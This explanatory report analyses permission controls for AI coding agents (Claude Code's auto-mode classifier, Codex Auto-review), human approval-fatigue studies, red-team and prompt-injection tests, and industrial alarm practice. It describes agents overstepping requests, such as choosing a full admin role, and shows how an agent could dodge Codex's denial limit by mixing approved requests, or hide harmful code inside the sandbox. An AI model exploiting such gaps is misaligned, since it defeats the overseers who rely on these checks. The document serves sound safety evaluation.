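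By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, and merges of code that no human has approved. A user can lift many of these blocks by consenting in the conversation, but must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. If the online shop's engineer has only asked for a tidier database, the classifier should block deletion of the address table until the engineer names that table. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague request as permission.

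Other blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add prohibitions of their own. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Claude Code also has a short list of requests that no mode approves automatically. These are requests to use tools that require the user's involvement, to take actions for which someone has written an "ask" rule, and to run commands that would delete a critical location such as the user's home folder. Users who skip all checks can switch off the prompt for the deletions. An "ask" rule is the closest thing Claude Code has to an approval that can't be delegated, but a rule about a command matches its wording, so it may not catch a different command with the same effect. The classifier also blocks the agent from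 typing into Claude Code's own interface, which Anthropic treats as an attempt to change its own permissions or oversight.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and continues, usually with a safer approach. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. Users can also review a list of recent blocks and approve one, after which the agent may try again.

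If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Users cannot change these limits, which Anthropic intends as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. The limits count only blocks, so they do not protect against an agent whose harmful actions the classifier keeps approving.

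In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the run reached either limit, since there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Claude Code still denies an action by default when nobody answers, and it also does so when the classifier fails to return a verdict. But the agent can make further attempts, and the classifier may miss something in any of them.

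An agent can also pass part of its task to a second agent. The classifier checks the assignment, each action the second agent takes, and its completed work. It can block the assignment or an action. If it finds a problem in the completed work, Claude Code still delivers the second agent's report but adds a warning to it.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. Only Team plan customers could use it, and an administrator had to agree first (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on 14 August (Hall, *PSA*, 9to5Mac, 2026).

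In late September, sessions on the Enterprise plan or through a cloud provider still started with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In a later edition of that documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their default is manual approval. Any user can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can disable auto mode.

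On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends auto mode beyond programming, but the safety data Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code.

### People and auto mode judge the same commands

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They answered Claude Code's permission prompts while doing coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

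The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both blocked the same 137 commands (143 − 6) and both allowed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
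|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company might want both checks, so that a command runs only if the person and auto mode each approve it. In this experiment, that rule would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%: 137 that both checks blocked, 800 that only auto mode blocked, and 6 that only the person blocked. Stopping those last 6 would have required someone to answer every prompt.

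The human check adds so little partly because people tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than 6. Some of the commands that both missed probably looked harmless.

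People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would account for some of the drop.

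The result is too large to be due to chance, but the study's design limits how far it applies to other settings. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Programmers protecting their own work might read more closely, although the testers could also have read more closely because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also commissioned the study of its own product. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

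The experiment also measured only recall, not the false alarm rate. The nearest figure is the 0.4% from March, which comes from an earlier version of the classifier and from Anthropic employees.

### Routine prompts and rare decisions

The planted command appeared among many routine ones, and people may be least alert in those conditions. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they do not approve everything Claude Code shows them. Plans arrive less often, describe the work in ordinary language and concern choices on which users have opinions.

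However, the 39% does not show that people catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and the option they choose, "No, keep planning", amounts to a request for revisions. Researchers would have to plant dangerous proposals among the plans, as the vendor did among the prompts, to find out how well people handle rare and serious decisions.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game that provides some evidence on how people perform when they expect danger. Players approve or deny an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three, while more than five in six testers missed the one dangerous command they saw. The game warns players about threats, and about 34% of its commands are dangerous,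 whereas the testers had no warning. The two groups, their commands and their time limits also differed, so the gap cannot measure the effect of expectation alone.

Players were best at catching obviously destructive commands, missing 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of the commands that read data the agent should not have read, such as password files. They did worst on three commands that ran a project script by name, where the danger was in the script's contents. The game displayed signs of that danger just above the prompt, but players still approved these commands 52.5% of the time. Paying more attention to the commands themselves would not have helped, because they looked ordinary.

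Players of the game also blocked safe commands, including a routine deletion of temporary build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Miss rates rose towards the end of each run, which may reflect fatigue or time running out. The author calls it a game, not an academic study, and the high share of threats makes its miss rate a poor estimate of what happens at work. Its comparison of different kinds of command is more useful because all players faced the same conditions.

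Amazon's security managers take a similar view of repeated approvals, based on their experience with other alarms. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares approvers with hospital nurses. On the first day a nurse responds to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms the nurse becomes less responsive, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to begin well too, but says "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He offers an analogy rather than measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. But the experiment and the approval figures from Claude Code support the same conclusion.

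Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for an outage it causes, even if nobody approved the particular command. Amazon also limits each agent's privileges and prohibits some destructive actions outright. The person who deployed the agent could still become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an action they could not realistically have foreseen. The limits on privileges matter more for safety than accountability does, since they work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

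### Harm in real sessions and under attack

An experiment with planted commands cannot show whether auto mode reduces harm in ordinary work, so Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity.

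Both percentages in this comparison are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that six of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode, and that the systems flag all six. If they flag 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the risk is the same. This could happen if auto-mode sessions are longer and give the systems more to flag. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The data are compatible with a real benefit, but a fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

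Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

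A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text on web pages and in other outside content could turn the agent against its user. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The test could show little about how much the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even when recent Claude models ran without the extra safeguards. The same evaluation covered OpenAI's Codex, whose Auto-review mode also replaces the human approver.

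### Independent tests of harder cases

An academic study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports a much worse result for auto mode on a different kind of task. The researchers tested it in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for routine software operations, such as cleaning up old code branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but may not specify which items the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how risky the action is. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct answer.

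Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier. These were edits to files inside the project, so a better classifier would make no difference to them. For example, when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents edited the files that record a system's state. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

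As Ji and colleagues say, these figures do not contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported in March, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The 81% also cannot be compared with the testers' 86.4%, because AmPermBench did not put the same requests to people. The difference between the tests indicates that auto mode blocks most obviously dangerous commands but is unreliable when the danger depends on what the user meant to permit. Anthropic found the same fault when it reviewed the classifier's misses.

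The miss rate among the 160 actions may also be out of date. In the test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model, Opus, did the labelling with some human checks, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The gap for file edits is less likely to be out of date, because most edits in the project folder still bypass the classifier, according to the later documentation.

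*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a related weakness. In two tasks, the user asked for the exact command the agent ran, and auto mode allowed it, but the command did more than its name suggested. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. Two cases are too few to show how often auto mode makes this mistake, but they show why an approver who sees only the command may not have enough information. The game's named scripts posed the same problem.

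The proposed solution is to run the command in an isolated environment first and give the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With these reports, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record, and the typical decision took about three seconds, about as long as without a report. A human approver could use the same evidence. The shop's engineer would find "this deletes 40,000 customer addresses" easier to judge than the text of a command.

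### Decisions that Anthropic still leaves to people

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which found that people paid poor attention to routine prompts. The advice depends on people reviewing better when reviews are rare and they know what is at stake. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

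Some customers already divide their work this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose satisfied customers for the article, so we can't tell from it how many users are this careful.

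Anthropic's other products also require human approval for some actions. In Cowork's browser panel, an automated check can review consequential actions, but Claude still asks the user before it buys something or shares personal data, 9to5Mac reports. Claude Duet, an agent for office work that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. It is not allowed to trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even if the user approves.

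## Codex Auto-review: a second agent that decides escalations

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Like Claude Code, it edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a mode in which a second Codex agent answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system, and the second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. It therefore has less to check than Claude Code's classifier, which receives almost every shell command.

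### The sandbox boundary

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before acting. In the recommended setting for a project under version control, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. It cannot use the network or change files elsewhere. A few folders inside the project, including the one that holds the version history, are also read-only.

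If a task requires more than this, Codex requests an escalation. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation page for the feature, lists the usual reasons: a command needs wider permissions, the sandbox has blocked a network request, a file lies outside the permitted folders, the agent wants to open a new website, or an outside tool requires approval. Auto-review, which OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", sends these requests to the reviewer agent and does not change the sandbox.

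Suppose the online shop's production database runs on another machine. The agent needs network access to reach it, so the proposal to delete the address table goes to the reviewer. But if the database is a file in the project folder, the agent can delete the table without review. The same is true if someone has already given the sandbox access to the production server so that the agent can run reports.

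Users can also let particular commands run outside the sandbox without review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", much as many Claude Code users had. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

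The OpenAI researchers blame such rules on frustration with constant prompts. They say frustrated users also switch off the sandbox or approve commands they do not understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, offers some independent evidence of careless approvals. Of the 105 who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other 97, a difference small enough to be chance, so developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to approve its actions more carefully.

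### What the reviewer sees and weighs

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

The reviewer receives tool results, so unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can check whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it. But those results can also contain planted instructions, and the agent's visible updates may persuade the reviewer that a harmful action is reasonable.

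The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The default policy covers four kinds of harm: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destroying things irreversibly. According to OpenAI, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient user authorisation, and the reviewer must deny critical-risk actions.

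Deleting the shop's address table would probably count as high risk. The decision would then depend on whether "tidy the database" authorises the deletion, which is the kind of question Claude Code's classifier often got wrong.

As with Claude Code, the wording of a request may hide its effect. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary build files. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, and in one version it also deletes the source code and version history. The researchers tested such hidden dangers on 102 tasks. With six existing approval systems, at least 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when the approver saw what the command had done in a trial run.

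Auto-review was not among the six systems. Its reviewer could read the Makefile before deciding, but in the usual setting the command would never be sent to the reviewer, because the files are inside the project folder. The sandbox would protect the version history but let the command delete the source code. The programmer could then recover whatever the history contained, but not recent work not yet saved to it.

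### What happens after a decision

If the reviewer approves a request, the action runs. If it denies the request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. The action also stays blocked if the review times out or fails for technical reasons, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

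Codex ends the agent's current turn (its work in response to one message) after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues say they monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and that stopping after repeated denials makes such attempts less likely.

An agent could avoid the limit on consecutive denials by mixing in requests that are approved, because any outcome other than a denial resets the count. If it alternated two denied requests with one approved request, its fourteenth review would still bring it to the limit of ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If only every sixth review ended in a denial, it would never have more than nine in the last 50 and could continue indefinitely.

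A user who disagrees with a denial can select it from a list and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval included as context. OpenAI says the reviewer can still deny the action if the policy does not let users override that type of denial.

### Changes since April

In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to use little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues noted that more powerful models did better in their tests at detecting risk and working out what the user intended.

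The software no longer names that model. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), an article on a programmer's blog, reports that a code change on 16 April replaced the fixed name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review", which OpenAI controls through remote settings. OpenAI's separate documentation page, which *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) from the same blog dates to 11 May, does not identify the underlying model either. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer who asked about the model was told only the name already shown on the usage dashboard.

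Because the name stays the same, OpenAI can improve the reviewer without asking every customer to change their settings, but customers cannot tell whether the April test results describe the reviewer they have now. The surrounding software has also kept changing. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's release notes, lists changes on 18 November to how Codex selects the reviewer and what it keeps in the reviewer's limited context.

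### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's statement that Auto-review stops to ask a person roughly 200 times less often. The ratios depend on the work and how each user sets up the sandbox.

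The snapshot shows the workload but not whether the 713 approvals were right. OpenAI tested the reviewer's decisions separately, using real requests to measure unnecessary denials. It measured recall on artificial cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Real escalations from March 2026 that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
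| Overeager actions | Artificial cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | Denied 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, selected attacks | Artificial cases of remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside services | Denied 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all attacks | The same, plus destructive deletion, data tampering and other attacks | Denied 90.2% |
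| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole records of agents' work | Denied at least one action in 96.1% |

The 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review also approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Some users may also have approved requests they should have refused. OpenAI reasonably presents the figure as a measure of usability, but it does not report how Auto-review would have judged the requests that users refused. Those results would have shown whether Auto-review catches the requests a careful person would refuse.

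"Prompt injection" means planting hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. The 99.3% recall covers only three types of attack, and recall across all types is 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the additional cases mostly because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the cases were mislabelled and the true recall is higher than 90.2%. A company worried about its database should still start from 90.2%, because the 99.3% figure excludes destructive deletion.

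The 96.1% cannot be compared with the other recall figures, because one denial anywhere in a record counts as a success. If a record contained three harmful actions and the reviewer caught each of them 66% of the time, independently of the others, it would catch at least one in about 96% of records:

1 − 0.34³ ≈ 0.96

In real use, the first harmful action might run before the reviewer denied the second or third. A score for whole records is therefore more useful for evaluating a monitor that reads an agent's work afterwards than an approver that has to stop each harmful action.

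OpenAI ran all these tests on its own product and did not publish the number of artificial cases, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. The outside evaluation that Anthropic published, which also covered Codex, tested only resistance to hostile text.

### When harmful requests are rare

A recall of 90.3% does not say how many harmful actions will run, because that also depends on how often agents propose them. OpenAI does not publish this rate. As an illustration, suppose that 1 in 1,000 escalations is harmful, that the reviewer catches 90.3% of those, and that it denies 0.9% of harmless requests, the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review denied. For 100,000 escalations:

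harmful requests = 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100

harmful requests denied = 100 × 0.903 ≈ 90

harmful requests approved = 100 − 90 ≈ 10

harmless requests denied = 99,900 × 0.009 ≈ 899

harmful share of denials = 90 ÷ (90 + 899) ≈ 9%

So about ten harmful actions would run, and roughly ten of every eleven denials would block something harmless. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, 100,000 escalations correspond to about 1.4 million actions by agents. Changing the assumed rate of harmful requests changes both results:

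| Harmful requests (assumed) | Harmful actions approved per 100,000 escalations | Harmful share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 97 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | about 1% |

In the middle case, the reviewer still lets people read far fewer requests for each harmful one they find. About one in eleven denied requests would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand requests overall. If three in seven denials ended with a question to the user, as in the snapshot, users would answer about 420 questions instead of 100,000.

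Most of those questions would still be false alarms, so users might learn to override denials by habit. They also could not catch the ten harmful actions that ran, because the reviewer approved them without asking anyone. To find those, someone has to check a sample of the approvals or use a monitor that watches for their effects.

The calculation counts every denial of a user-approved request as a mistake, though some may have been correct. It also applies recall measured on artificial cases to real ones, which may be easier or harder to recognise. It shows the scale of the problem, but the actual number of failures could be quite different.

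### Why OpenAI separates the two roles

Codex uses a separate reviewer agent to decide escalations. Trębacz and colleagues argue against asking the working agent to judge its own requests more carefully, because training optimises it to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish and only decides whether one action should run.

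They add that a separate decision makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. Developers can give the reviewer thousands of stored requests, count its mistakes, change the policy and repeat the test without running the original tasks again.

The practical reason is convincing, and the published figures illustrate it. The argument about pressure is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how the working agent and a separate reviewer judge the same requests, and OpenAI did not report that comparison. Separating the roles removes one reason for approving a bad request, the pressure to finish the task, but the reviewer is also a Codex agent and may share the working agent's errors.

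### Limits that OpenAI states

OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the Auto-review agent into approving commands that the user had not approved. The company was working on fixes, but Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to guarantee security. They call Auto-review a compromise that is less predictable than a traditional security rule but can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

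They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. It could also work entirely inside the sandbox, for example by adding a hidden weakness to code that the shop will later install on its servers. Writing that code would require no escalation, so the reviewer would have nothing to judge.

For these risks they recommend additional monitoring, including monitors that read the model's private reasoning, which Auto-review does not see. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses an AI triage agent for security alerts about Codex. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert, the agent reads the logs of what the user asked for and what Codex did, then passes its analysis to the security team. People assess that analysis, whereas in Auto-review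 the AI system makes the decision.

### What is left for a person to approve

Under Auto-review, people make their main decisions before the agent starts, when the user or the company sets the sandbox, the command rules and the reviewer's policy. After that, a person sees only the actions that the reviewer stops and for which the agent finds no safer route. Any approval the reviewer gives is therefore delegable. The reviewer can give even the approvals that are "always" required according to OpenAI's documentation, such as those for outside tools self-labeled as destructive.

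OpenAI's administrators set limits on Codex that employees cannot override. Their settings prevent Codex from running without a sandbox, block some websites and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Other companies can set similar limits and can also prevent their staff from using Auto-review.

Companies can also write their own policy for the reviewer in ordinary language. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* suggests one that requires explicit user approval for every change to the files that define a company's servers and networks. A model applies this policy, even though it sounds like a non-delegable approval. If the model misreads the policy, fails to recognise a relevant file or wrongly decides that the user has approved, the change goes ahead without a person's consent.

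Rules that ordinary software enforces are more dependable. OpenAI's guide to command rules describes three settings: "allow" runs a command outside the sandbox without asking, "prompt" requires a request each time, and "forbidden" blocks the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. But Auto-review takes over requests that would normally pause for a person, including those from "prompt" rules.

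According to Releasebot, the documentation for version 0.167.0, released on 5 November 2026, covers another type of rule, "prompt-user", which requires fresh human approval. This is the closest Codex comes to an approval that cannot be delegated. Requests to control a new application on the user's computer also go to the user, even with Auto-review on.

To reserve deletions for a person, the shop could write a "prompt-user" rule for the command that deletes tables. Like an "ask" rule in Claude Code, this rule would match only the command's wording, so the shop would also have to give the agent a database account that cannot delete tables.

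## How escalation triggers and response deadlines are set

An organization that requires a person to approve database table deletions by an AI agent has decided who answers those requests. It still has to decide which other actions trigger a request, how long each request may wait, and what happens if nobody responds. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations faced these questions long before AI agents existed, because a few control-room operators have to respond to alarms from thousands of sensors.

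### Alarms in industrial control rooms

Most plants follow two documents on alarm systems. One is the standard ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, published in 2009 and updated in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as IEC 62682, and ISA has begun a third revision. The other is EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

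In alarm management, an alarm tells an operator about a problem that requires action. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the main principles in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, including that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to complete that response before the situation escalates.

Engineers work out each alarm's response time and priority in advance. In the procedure in *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a guide from the control equipment maker Rockwell Automation, they first check that the alarm is valid. Next they record what happens if the operator does nothing, the cause, the corrective action and the response time. They then assign a priority based on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will arrive. An alarm for an acid tank that will overflow in five minutes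 therefore gets a higher priority than one for the same tank when it has three hours left. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay compared consequences using a matrix that covers people, the environment, assets, quality and productivity.

EEMUA recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The actual shares in industry were 25%, 40% and 35%, according to a briefing note from the Energy Institute (2011), a professional body. When a third of all alarms are marked "high", operators get little help from the label in deciding which to handle first.

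Control systems separately track whether a problem still exists and whether anyone has acknowledged it. If the pressure in a tank rises and then falls again before anyone responds, the alarm is inactive but unacknowledged. Software such as PyAutomation keeps it in that state until an operator acknowledges it, so that a brief problem does not go unnoticed. Some alarms also "latch", meaning they stay on after the reading returns to normal until someone resets them, for example after a physical inspection. OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, allows any type of alarm to latch. Alerts about agents often need to latch. If the shop's agent copies customer addresses for three minutes and stops, network traffic returns to normal, but the addresses have still been copied.

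Operators can also silence alarms. Under the OPC standard, an operator "shelves" an alarm, while the system "suppresses" one for programmed reasons, such as a more serious alarm with the same cause. The system still processes shelved and suppressed alarms in the background, but not disabled ones. ISA-18.2 treats shelving as temporary and calls for controls that bring the alarm back. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, puts shelved alarms on a separate list and advises against filtering, which makes an alarm unavailable to the operator. A company could handle muted alerts about agents the same way, with an expiry time and a list that the next shift can read.

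EEMUA recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or 144 a day, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. An operator can manage at most about 12 an hour over the long term, according to an article from Emerson, which sells control systems. Emerson notes that these targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are informed rules of thumb. The Energy Institute's figures for actual plants were far higher, with power stations averaging 2,000 alarms a day and peaking at 350 in ten minutes.

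An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. According to IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a flood usually starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. In July 1994, a flood preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. The staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute, for two operators. The lessons in IChemE's summary of the accident include documenting the response to each alarm and limiting the total to what an operator can monitor.

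Operators can fail to respond correctly even to a well-designed alarm. HSE's *Control systems* says that designers typically assume an operator will fail one time in ten, and that one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over training, instructions and alarm design. If a plant relies on an operator's response to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls for extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing for that alarm. If the response has to cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, the plant must meet a stricter standard for safety systems. Companies that rely on a person to stop an AI agent's worst actions rarely have to show that they have taken comparable measures.

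### What can trigger an escalation

A plant alarm usually compares one reading with a limit. An escalation trigger for an AI agent can use any of several properties of the agent's action, and each trigger misses some harmful cases. The table applies six triggers to the online shop.

| Trigger | Example | Harmful case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Deleting a table that has no backup | Many small, reversible changes that together do damage |
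| Cost | An order above £5,000 | Two orders of £4,000 for the same purchase |
| Scope | Opening payroll files while tidying customer tables | A harmful action within the agent's permissions |
| Low confidence | The agent cannot tell whether a table is in use | A mistake about which the agent is confident |
| Novelty | The first upload to an unfamiliar address | Theft through a service the shop uses every day |
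| Random sampling | A person checks one action in every hundred | Most individual harmful actions |

Irreversibility is the most widely recommended trigger. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a way for agents to check their plans against rules, but it requires a human to confirm irreversible actions even if they appear to comply with every rule. Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uses much the same three levels as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* but sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility.

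Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Deleting the address table, for example, is reversible if a recent backup exists and someone has checked that it works. A rule that lists "delete table" as irreversible will therefore stop many harmless deletions. Relying on the agent's claim about a backup will let some harmful ones through, but the software that enforces the rule could look up the backup itself.

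Some escalation triggers are based on cost, which is easy to measure. In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents, Besanson (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose orders of €50,000 or more go to a manager. The rule checks which tool the agent is calling and the amount of the order. Besanson prefers such rules because ordinary software can evaluate them quickly and always gives the same answer. He calls it "structurally suspect" to ask another language model whether an action is acceptable, because that adds delay and the same unpredictability that the check is meant to limit.

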